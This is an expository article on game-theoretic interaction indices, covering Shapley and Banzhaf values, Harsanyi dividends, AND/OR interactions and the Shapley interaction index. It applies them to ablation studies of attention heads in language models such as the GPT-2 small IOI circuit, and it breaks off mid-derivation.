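# Interaction Indices for Synergy and Redundancy among Neural Network Components

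## Why single-component scores miss joint effects

An interaction index is a number that scores what a group of parts does jointly, beyond what its members do separately. The first such indices come from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players produce and share a payoff. Machine-learning researchers borrowed them to explain how a model's input features combine, and some now compute them for parts inside neural networks, mostly language models. This last use belongs to mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this field from other approaches partly by its use of interventions, in which the researcher changes something inside the network and observes the effect on the output.

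The usual intervention removes one component and measures how much worse the model performs. This works well enough when components act independently, but single-component scores can be badly misleading when two components depend on each other or can replace each other.

### Components, features and ablation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight and adds a transformed, weighted mix of their contents to the current position. It "attends" most to the positions with the largest weights. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are small blocks of neurons that transform the vector at each position separately. The model converts the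 final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, which many experiments in this field use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Researchers also work with internal features, which are directions in the residual stream that seem to represent something, such as "this text is in French". Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few such directions, and they can extract millions of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes heads and neurons as coordinates of the architecture and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

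Ablating a component means replacing its output while the rest of the network runs as usual. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is a problem because later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. The paper found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, such as a sentence with different names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends resample ablation over zero and mean ablation, because the experimenter then decides exactly what differs between the two inputs. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run, and denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted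 run.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places ablation methods on one scale, where +1 is a component's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a contrasting prompt, and 0 is the midpoint. Zero and mean ablation land at points on this scale that vary from prompt to prompt and that the experimenter has not chosen. Two experiments that ablate the same head may therefore remove different amounts of its signal.

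### Measuring the damage

The standard example is a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 such prompts, and the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time.

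Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most among the common metrics. Each component adds its piece to the residual stream, and the logits are close to linear in that stream, so contributions add up in logit units. Probabilities don't add up this way, because the same +2 on a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise both names' logits equally. However, it can go up merely because an ablation lowered the wrong answer's logit, so it helps to look at the two logits separately as well.

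### A network as a cooperative game

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treated a trained image network as a cooperative game, and the same setup applies to language models. The players are the n units that the experimenter can keep or ablate, and N is the set of all players. A coalition S is a subset of N that the experimenter keeps while ablating the rest, without retraining. The value function v assigns to each coalition the number that the experimenter then measures, so v(N) is the measurement for the intact model and v(∅) is the measurement for the model with every player ablated.

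The experimenter chooses what counts as a player. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) use attention heads as players, each with a gate set to 1 or 0, and define v as accuracy on a language task minus the accuracy with all heads removed. The subtraction makes v(∅) zero without changing the differences between coalitions. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) instead uses a head's three inputs, the query, key and value channels, as players. Anything that is not a player stays in place throughout. Wang and colleagues ablated heads but left the MLPs intact in their main experiments, so their measurements describe what heads do given working MLPs.

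The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that lacks i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and the players in S are the context. Ablating i alone from the intact model measures only the contribution in the largest context, N∖{i}. This contribution, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), is the ablation damage of i.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages over contexts instead. Line the players up in random order, add them one at a time, and take the average of what i adds when its turn comes:

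φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S without i, and the weights give each size of S the same total weight. Shapley values are efficient, meaning they add up to v(N) − v(∅). Interchangeable players get equal values, a player that never changes a coalition's value gets zero, and each player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in the two games. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions.

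The Banzhaf value gives every context the same weight, whatever its size:

β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Banzhaf value is a player's average marginal contribution when a fair coin toss decides whether to keep each other player. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* that it meets the same conditions as the Shapley value except efficiency. Take a game worth 1 when all three players are present and 0 otherwise. A player matters only when both others are present, so its Shapley value is 1/3 and its Banzhaf value is 1/4. The three Banzhaf values therefore add up to 3/4 rather than 1. With two players, the two formulas give the same values.

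Both averages take a lot of computation to calculate exactly. A model with 144 heads has 2¹⁴⁴ coalitions, around 10⁴³, so in practice researchers estimate the averages from samples. The logic is easier to see in games small enough to write out in full.

### Three games with two heads

Suppose two heads are the only players. In the AND game, the model gets the answer only if both heads work. In the OR game, either head alone is enough. In the SUM game, each head adds one unit regardless of the other.

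| | AND | OR | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v({1}) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v({1,2}) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fall when one head leaves the intact model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rise when one head joins the empty model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each head | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Discrete derivative of the pair | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Removing one head from the intact model lowers performance by 1 in both the AND game and the SUM game, so the heads look equally important in the two games even though they work quite differently. In the OR game, removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who tested only single removals would therefore call both heads useless.

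This kind of redundancy is easy to find. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a classifier that recognises French. Replacing any one word of a long French sentence with an English word doesn't change the classifier's output. Zhang and colleagues met the same problem when scoring training examples. After they duplicated every example in a dataset, all the leave-one-out scores dropped to zero because removing any single example changed nothing.

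Single-component scores miss a different case if we start with both heads ablated and restore one. OR and SUM now look alike, and the AND heads appear to have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that, in patching, noising single components finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

The Shapley value uses both contexts but still doesn't distinguish the two games. For two players it is the average of the rise and the fall in the table, which is 1/2 for every head in both the AND game and the OR game. Both games are worth 1 in total and the heads in each are interchangeable, so any score that adds up to the total and gives interchangeable heads equal scores must also return 1/2.

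Ghorbani and Zou say that their formula accounts for interactions, and they give the example of two neurons that help when both are present or both absent but do harm when only one is present. If the good states have value 1 and the bad ones 0, each neuron's marginal contribution is −1 when the other is absent and +1 when the other is present. These average to a Shapley value of 0, the same as for a neuron that does nothing, so the score misses the interaction even though the formula includes every coalition.

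### The discrete derivative of a pair

What the average loses, a difference keeps. For players i and j in a context S, the discrete derivative is

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction between i and j is the marginal contribution of i when j is present minus its marginal contribution when j is absent, and it is symmetric in i and j. In the two-head games, it equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for SUM. AND is the model case of synergy, where players achieve together what they do not achieve separately, and OR is the model case of redundancy, where players can substitute for one another. The pair of neurons above has an interaction of +2.

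For larger sets, MacLeod and colleagues suggest saving compute by ablating a group of heads together and comparing the damage with the sum of the single-head damages. A mismatch means that some interaction exists, but it doesn't show which heads are involved. A match can mean either that there are no interactions or that several cancel. Joint damage minus summed damages is +1 for OR and −1 for AND, which is the opposite sign from the discrete derivative of v.

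The metric can also create an interaction. If two heads each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0, they form a SUM game in logits, with a derivative of 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. Converting the logit difference to the probability of the right name against the wrong one changes the four values to 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and the derivative to about −0.28. The heads now look partly redundant because a probability cannot rise above 1.

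In a network with n components, a pair has one discrete derivative for each context, or 2ⁿ⁻² in total. The derivative in the empty context is called the Harsanyi dividend. Interaction indices differ mainly in which contexts they use and how they weight them.

### The IOI circuit

Much of the experimental work on heads concerns the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for some behaviour. Theirs contains 26 heads in seven roles. The label 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

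| Role | Heads | What they do in "When Mary and John … John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and signal the repetition by this second route |
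| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying once the name movers are gone |

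The circuit has both AND-like and OR-like arrangements. A name mover without the S-inhibition signal attends more to "John", so those two roles depend on each other in series, which is AND-like. The name movers and their backups run in parallel, which is OR-like. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same ablation lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, and that ablating the name movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times the damage of the sum of the single ablations. Real redundancy is usually partial, so a head with a backup looks less important than it is but seldom looks entirely useless.

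Researchers dispute whether the backups switch on. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the upstream signal in steps instead of deleting it. Seven of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach responded roughly linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. In their account, these heads always oppose the signal, and ablation only removes that opposition. A discrete derivative cannot distinguish between these two mechanisms because it uses only the values of v at the two endpoints, which can be the same for both.

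Single ablations can also miss the joint effect of MLPs. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out any one MLP after the first layer did little, but knocking out all of them together took the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so that the model preferred the wrong name. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose a gap between the circuit and the full model. Removing random sets, or all the heads in a role, produced only small gaps. A greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several roles in combinations that they mostly could not interpret.

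## Harsanyi dividends and the Möbius transform

The discrete derivative of a pair in the empty context is one case of a quantity that exists for groups of any size. The Harsanyi dividend of a group T is

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · v(L)

The sum runs over all subsets L of T, including ∅ and T itself. For the smallest groups this gives

m(∅) = v(∅)

m({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅)

m({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

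m({1,2,3}) = v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) − v(∅)

The dividend is what the members of T produce together beyond what the smaller groups inside T account for. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) illustrates this with words as players. In "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that meaning. The effect of that meaning therefore belongs to the dividend of the three-word group rather than to that of any smaller group within it.

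A dividend of order k takes 2ᵏ runs of the model, so a pair needs four runs and a triple eight. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every measurement of v has an independent error with variance σ², a dividend of order k has variance 2ᵏσ², because it adds or subtracts 2ᵏ such errors. At order 10, the standard deviation is 32 times that of a single measurement.

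### Inversion and unanimity games

Dividends lose no information. Adding up the dividends of all groups inside a coalition returns the coalition's value:

v(S) = Σ m(T), over all T ⊆ S

To prove this, we substitute the definition of each m(T) and collect the terms that contain v(L) for some L ⊆ S. Each set T with L ⊆ T ⊆ S contributes one such term, with sign (−1)^(|T| − |L|). If S contains d players that are not in L, then C(d, k) of these sets have k more players than L. The coefficient of v(L) is therefore Σ C(d, k)(−1)ᵏ = (1 − 1)ᵈ, which is 1 when d = 0 and 0 otherwise. Since d = 0 only when L = S, the sum equals v(S).

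No other set of numbers has this property, because v determines the dividends one coalition size at a time. The value v(∅) fixes m(∅), the values of single players then fix their dividends, the values of pairs then fix theirs, and so on for larger coalitions.

The unanimity game on a group T is worth 1 if the coalition contains every member of T and 0 otherwise, so it is an AND gate. The inversion formula writes v as a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by the dividend of its group. There are 2ⁿ unanimity games, one for each coalition (counting the constant game for T = ∅), and every game is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The unanimity games are therefore a basis, and the dividends are the coordinates of v in it. Li and Zhang call the dividends AND interactions because each one is the weight on an AND gate.

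Shapley used these games and coefficients in 1953 to prove that his value is unique. The economist John Harsanyi interpreted the coefficients as dividends in work on bargaining between 1958 and 1963. In his model, every coalition pays dividends to its members, and a player's payoff is the sum of the dividends it receives. In 1964 the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota published a general theory of this kind of inversion for partially ordered sets. It covers sums over subsets as well as August Möbius's nineteenth-century formula for sums over the divisors of a whole number. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) derives that, for subsets, the Möbius function in Rota's theory is the alternating sign. The step from v to m is therefore also called the Möbius transform. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*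 (2025) extends both the transform and the Shapley value to directed graphs and to games whose values are vectors.

### Three heads in AND and in OR

Suppose three heads are the only players. In the AND game, v is 1 when all three work and 0 otherwise. In the OR game, v is 1 when at least one works and 0 otherwise.

| Group | Dividend in the AND game | Dividend in the OR game |
|---|---|---|
| Each single head | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
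| Each pair | 0 − (0 + 0) + 0 = 0 | 1 − (1 + 1) + 0 = −1 |
| All three | 1 − (0 + 0 + 0) + (0 + 0 + 0) − 0 = +1 | 1 − (1 + 1 + 1) + (1 + 1 + 1) − 0 = +1 |
| Sum over all groups | 1 | 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 |

The AND game is a unanimity game, so it has one nonzero dividend. The OR game has seven, and their signs alternate with order. The dividend is 1 for each single head, −1 for each of the three pairs, and 1 for the triple. They sum to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, the value of the game with all three heads present.

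Li and Zhang list a recursive property of dividends that explains the pattern. The dividend of T together with another player i equals the dividend of T when i is always present, minus the dividend of T when i is absent. In the OR game, two heads have a dividend of −1 when the third is absent and 0 when it is present, because they then change nothing. The dividend of the triple is therefore 0 − (−1) = +1. It is positive because the redundancy between two heads disappears once a third head makes both unnecessary.

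When n heads are purely redundant, every group of odd size has a dividend of +1 and every group of even size has a dividend of −1. If the three name movers and eight backups of the IOI circuit were perfect substitutes, they would have 2,047 nonzero dividends, each with absolute value 1. The three-player AND and OR games both have a third-order dividend of +1, so distinguishing them also requires the dividends of pairs and single players.

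Partial redundancy, the usual kind in real circuits, gives dividends that shrink in magnitude as order increases. Suppose each of three heads independently succeeds half the time and one success is enough. Then v is 1/2 with one head, 3/4 with two and 7/8 with three, so the dividends are 1/2 for each head, −1/4 for each pair and 1/8 for the triple.

Players whose effects multiply also have dividends at every order. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) treats games in which player i multiplies some quantity by a factor aᵢ and v is the resulting product minus 1. The dividend of a group is then the product of (aᵢ − 1) over its members. If each of three heads doubles the odds of the right name, starting from odds of 1, the values are 1, 3 and 7 for one, two and three heads, and all seven dividends equal +1. If v is instead measured in log-odds,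 the heads' effects add and every dividend above order one is zero, so here too the interaction comes only from the choice of metric.

### The Shapley value as shared dividends

The Shapley value of a player is an equal share of every dividend that the player helps to produce:

φ(i) = Σ m(T) / |T|, over all T that contain i

This formula follows from the four conditions in the previous section. Consider a unanimity game on T, multiplied by m(T). Players outside T never change any coalition's value, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable and their shares must add up to m(T), so each gets m(T)/|T|. Since v is a sum of such games, and the Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of their Shapley values, each player's Shapley value is the sum of m(T)/|T| over all coalitions T that contain that player. Averaging over random arrival orders gives the same result, because a member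 of T adds m(T) only if it arrives last among the members, which happens with probability 1/|T|.

In the three-head AND game, each head gets a third of the only nonzero dividend, or 1/3. In the OR game, each head gets its own dividend, half of each of its two pair dividends and a third of the triple dividend, which add up to 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. The two games have identical Shapley values despite very different dividends, for the same reason as with two heads.

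In a less symmetric game, the players' shares differ. Suppose the model succeeds when head 3 works together with head 1 or head 2, a simplified picture of an upstream head that feeds two interchangeable ones. The nonzero dividends are +1 for {1,3}, +1 for {2,3} and −1 for the triple, which corrects for counting the success twice when all three heads are present. Head 3 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and heads 1 and 2 get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

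### What the empty coalition does to a dividend

The term m(∅) belongs to no player, and, as *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes, it does not enter the Shapley value. Adding the same constant to the value of every coalition changes only this term.

By contrast, changing v(∅) alone changes every dividend, because v(∅) appears in all of them. Suppose that in the three-head AND game the fully ablated model scores 0.1 because of an artifact of the ablation method, and all other values stay the same. Each single head then has a spurious dividend of −0.1, each pair has a spurious dividend of +0.1, and the triple's dividend falls from 1 to 0.9.

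This matters in a network because the fully ablated model is the state furthest from the model that was trained. If all 144 heads of GPT-2 small are players, the dividend of two heads is computed from four runs, each with at least 142 heads ablated. If the model cannot do the task in any of these runs, the dividend is near zero, however strongly the two heads interact in the intact model.

The usual remedy is to use fewer players. Chen and colleagues choose 8 to 10 words per input as players in their main experiments and leave the remaining words in place as a fixed background, partly because there would otherwise be too many coalitions. But moving a player into the background alters the other dividends. By the recursion above, fixing player i in place changes the dividend of T from m(T) to m(T) + m(T ∪ {i}). In the three-head OR game, fixing head 3 in place changes the dividend of heads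 1 and 2 from −1 to −1 + 1 = 0. A group's dividend depends on the list of players and the ablation method, so published values are comparable only when both match.

### Starting from the intact model

The same transform also works from the intact model, where ablation experiments usually start. For a nonempty group T, Li and Zhang define the OR interaction as

o(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · v(N∖L), over all L ⊆ T

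For one head, o({i}) is the ablation damage, v(N) − v(N∖{i}). For two heads, it is the joint damage minus the two single damages, the comparison MacLeod and colleagues suggest. In general, o(T) is the dividend of T in the game whose value for a set of players is the damage from removing them. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) proves the equivalent statement for input features, that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states exchanged.

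The inversion formula changes accordingly:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ o(T), over all T that share at least one player with S

Each term is now an OR gate, which contributes its full amount if at least one member of T is present. In Li and Zhang's example, "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the sentence negative.

The three-head games swap coefficients in this basis. In the OR game, removing one or two heads does no damage, so o is 0 for singles and pairs and +1 for the triple. In the AND game, removing any head causes damage of 1, so o is +1 for singles, −1 for pairs and +1 for the triple. Redundancy that takes seven terms in the AND basis takes one in the OR basis, and the reverse is true of synergy. Coefficients may therefore alternate in sign simply because the researcher chose the less convenient basis.

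However, the short description in the OR basis depends on perfect redundancy. For the three heads that each succeed half the time, all seven OR interactions equal 1/8, because o(T) is the probability that exactly the heads in T succeed and every combination is equally likely. This description is easy to interpret because every coefficient is positive, but it is no shorter than the one in dividends.

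### Is a sparse AND-OR description unique?

A network may contain both kinds of arrangement, so Li and Zhang combine the bases. They split v into two parts, describe one with AND terms and the other with OR terms, and search for the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients. This penalty, also used in Lasso regression, tends to push small coefficients to zero. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) use the same procedure on fine-tuned and pruned networks.

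*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) finds that between 10 and 79 terms per input, on average, have a salient effect in the models tested, out of about 2,000 possible terms. The 100 largest terms reproduce the models' outputs on all masked versions of an input almost exactly (R² = 0.997). These results are strong evidence that a short description exists, but they don't establish that it is the only one, or that its terms are the ones the network really uses.

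The uniqueness proofs apply only to each basis on its own. The combined description has 2ⁿ⁺¹ coefficients but only 2ⁿ values to match, so many combinations fit perfectly. Chen and colleagues give a logical function of five variables that can be written with either three AND terms and one OR term or six AND terms. The first form does at least have the lower penalty, with a total of 4 rather than 6.

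Measured values can't always show whether two heads act independently or interact. In the SUM game, each of two heads adds one unit, so the game can be written as the sum of two single-head terms. It can also be written as the sum of an AND term and an OR term on the pair, because only the OR term contributes 1 when one head is present, and both terms contribute 1 when both heads are present. The first description has two independent heads, while the second has a synergy and a redundancy of equal strength. Both have two terms with coefficients that total 2, and any mixture of the two descriptions has the same total.

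More generally, whenever v(N) exceeds v(∅), the penalty ties all descriptions that have no negative coefficients. In the intact model every AND and OR gate is on, so the coefficients, excluding the constant, must sum to v(N) − v(∅). The sum of their absolute values cannot be smaller than this, and it reaches this minimum when no coefficient is negative.

The effect is large in practice. Chen and colleagues ran the extraction twice on the same sentences and networks, with different random starting values for the split, and compared the 100 strongest interactions from each run.

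| Network (sentiment task) | Shared AND interactions | Shared OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

Ten words have 1,024 subsets, so two random selections of 100 would share about 10%, and some of the reported overlaps are barely higher than that. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different local minima, but the penalty is a convex function of the split, so any local minimum is also a global one. The runs must have either reached equally good descriptions or stopped before the search converged, and we cannot tell from the reported overlaps which happened more often.

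Their remedy is to analyse several networks at once and favour interactions that all of them share. For one example sentence, this raised the number of shared terms among the strongest 50 from 16 to 25. Agreement between networks is a reasonable extra criterion, but because the method searches for a split that produces agreement, it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent extractions.

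AND and OR gates are also a choice of vocabulary, and Zhang, Ren and Lou acknowledge that other representations are possible. The circuit in which head 3 needs head 1 or head 2 is simple to state, yet it takes three terms in either basis because neither has a term for a gate inside a gate. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use a third basis, made of parity functions, which depend on whether the number of present players in a group is odd or even. Its coefficients are

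F(T) = (1 / 2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · v(S), over all coalitions S

The number of nonzero terms depends on both the game and the basis. If a model succeeds exactly when an odd number of three heads is present, the parity basis needs only two terms, a constant of 1/2 and −1/2 on the triple. The same game has dividends of +1 on each single head, −2 on each pair and +4 on the triple. The three-head AND game has only one nonzero dividend but eight parity coefficients, each of size 1/8.

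### Interaction indices as weighted sums of dividends

Dividends also describe what happens outside the empty context. The discrete derivative of a group S in a context C is the sum of the dividends of S and of every larger group that S forms with players from C:

Δ_S(C) = Σ m(S ∪ R), over all R ⊆ C

In the empty context this is m(S) alone. In the intact model it is the sum of the dividends of all groups that contain S.

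An index that averages the derivative over contexts therefore multiplies each dividend m(T) by the probability that a randomly chosen context contains the members of T outside S. Let S have s players and T have t. If each player outside S is included independently with probability 1/2, this probability is (1/2)^(t − s), and the result is the Banzhaf interaction index. If every context size is equally likely, the probability is 1/(t − s + 1), and the result is the Shapley interaction index. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights to compute interactions directly from dividends. It also derives corresponding formulas for indices that stop at a chosen order and distribute the larger dividends among smaller groups. Every index in the next three sections is a weighted sum of dividends, and the weights determine how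 much the larger groups count.

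## The Shapley interaction index

The Harsanyi dividend measures a group in the empty context, and most ablation studies measure it in the intact model. The Shapley interaction index averages over both of these contexts and all those in between. For a group T of t players in a game with n players, it is

I(T) = Σ [ s! (n − s − t)! / (n − t + 1)! ] · Δ_T(S)

The sum runs over all contexts S that contain no member of T, s is the number of players in S, and Δ_T(S) is the discrete derivative of T in context S. When T is a single player, the formula gives the Shapley value.

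Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal (2006), in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, trace the version for pairs to Guillermo Owen, who proposed it in 1972 for superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by joining. Murofushi and Soneda arrived at the same formula in 1993 while studying decisions with several criteria, where the players are criteria such as price and safety, and v is the weight of each combination. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) credits Michel Grabisch with extending the index to groups of any size in 1997. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, then derived it from axioms.

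### How the weights work

The context of T can contain anywhere from 0 to n − t players, so there are n − t + 1 possible sizes. Choose a size with equal probability, and then choose one of the C(n − t, s) contexts of that size, again with equal probability. The probability of any particular context is

1/(n − t + 1) · 1/C(n − t, s) = s! (n − s − t)! / (n − t + 1)!

which is its weight in the formula. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens (2000), in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, therefore interpret the index as the expected interaction when the group joins a random context.

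Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) explain in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that the same probabilities come from ordering the players at random. If we merge the members of T into one artificial player and shuffle it with the others, the players ahead of it form the context. The artificial player is equally likely to be in any of the n − t + 1 positions, so every context size is equally likely.

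For two of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, a context can contain from 0 to 142 other heads, and each of these 143 sizes has a total weight of about 0.7%. The empty context and the context with all 142 other heads are each the only one of their size, so each has the full 0.7%. For contexts with exactly 71 other heads, the 0.7% is divided among nearly 4 × 10⁴¹ of them.

This weighting can make the index understate how strongly two heads interact in the working model. If a model fails completely at a task once it loses more than a quarter of its heads, about three quarters of the average consists of derivatives near zero.

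### Four axioms

Grabisch and Roubens showed that only one index agrees with the Shapley value for single players and satisfies four axioms.

Linearity means that if one measurement is a weighted sum of others, its interaction scores are the same weighted sum of the others' scores. In the IOI task, a pair's score on the logit difference is its score on the logit of "Mary" minus its score on the logit of "John". Researchers also get the same result whether they average the scores across prompts or average the measurements first and then compute the scores.

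If a player adds the same amount to every coalition, the dummy axiom requires the index to equal that amount for the player alone and zero for every larger group that includes the player. For example, a head that raises the logit of "Mary" by a fixed amount, whatever the other heads do, has zero interaction with them.

Symmetry means that relabelling the players doesn't change any scores. This is a natural requirement for members of a committee, but a stronger assumption for a transformer, whose heads are arranged in a fixed order of layers. The index gives a context of 50 early heads the same weight as a context of 50 late heads, even if the late heads receive little useful input when the early ones are missing.

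Recursivity is the recursive property of dividends, applied to the index. For any member j of T, the score of T is the score of T∖{j} when j is always present, minus the score of T∖{j} when j is always absent. For two heads i and j, the score is the Shapley value of i with j always kept, minus the Shapley value of i with j always ablated.

### Merging two heads into one

Grabisch and Roubens gave two equivalent versions of recursivity. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, present the other one, which uses a reduced game. Heads i and j become a single player [ij], so the researcher either keeps both or ablates both. The interaction is then

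I({i, j}) = φ([ij]) − φ(i, with j absent) − φ(j, with i absent)

In the three-head AND game, merging heads 1 and 2 leaves an AND game between [12] and head 3, so [12] has a Shapley value of 1/2. Head 1 has a Shapley value of 0 when head 2 is absent, because the AND game needs all three heads, and the same is true of head 2 without head 1. The interaction is therefore 1/2 − 0 − 0 = 1/2. In the three-head OR game, [12] again has a Shapley value of 1/2, but heads 1 and 2 now also get 1/2 each when the other is absent, because the remaining head is in a two-player OR game with head 3. The interaction is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2.

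This always agrees with the formula because all three Shapley values average over the same contexts with the same weights. In each context S, the three marginal contributions combine to

[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S)] − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] − [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

which is the discrete derivative of the pair. For a larger group, the researcher merges all the members and subtracts the score of every smaller group inside it, measured with the remaining members absent.

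*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) applied the pairwise version of the index to living neurons. The players were eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and v was the worm's success in moving towards a chemical. Earlier laser experiments covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations, and a statistical model predicted v for the rest. In cross-validation, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical.

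The neuron pairs ASE and ASH had a negative interaction with each other for three of the four chemicals. Kaufman and colleagues generally associate a negative score with redundancy, but here they describe it as suppression. ASE contributes less when ASH is intact, and ASH on average makes the worm worse at the task. To identify the suppression, they needed the values of the individual neurons as well as the interaction score.

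### Why the axioms force the formula

By linearity, the score of T is a weighted sum of the values v(S) of all coalitions S. The dummy axiom makes this score zero in every game where some member i of T changes nothing, so that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. This is possible only if v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) have opposite weights whenever S excludes i. The same holds for every member of T, so the weight changes sign each time a member of T joins a context. The terms therefore group into discrete derivatives, with one weight for each context.

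Symmetry makes each weight depend only on the sizes of the group, the context and the game. Recursivity then determines the weights by removing one player at a time from both the group and the game. After t − 1 steps, a group of t players is reduced to one player in a game with n − t + 1 players, and the Shapley weights for that game are the weights in the formula. Starting from the Banzhaf value for single players instead gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

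Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursivity axiom "tailor-made" and point out that it determines every group's score from the single-player values alone, so the other axioms add little for larger groups. The criticism is fair, because an axiom that already specifies how to compute the index gives little independent reason to accept it.

A condition on partnerships can replace the recursivity axiom. A partnership is a group whose members have no effect on any coalition of outsiders until all of them are present. The condition requires a partnership's interaction to equal its value in the reduced game, where its members are merged into a single player. This is easier to accept than recursivity because the members of a partnership already act as one component. Given linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom that also covers partnerships, the two are equivalent.

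### The dividend form

The partnership condition also gives a second way to derive the weights that the index puts on dividends, without averaging over contexts. Write v as a sum of unanimity games, with m(U) as the weight of the game on U. If U lacks some member of T, that member changes nothing in the unanimity game, and T scores zero. If U contains all of T, then T is a partnership. Merging it leaves |U| − t + 1 players who are all necessary for success, so the merged player's Shapley value is 1/(|U| − t + 1). By linearity,

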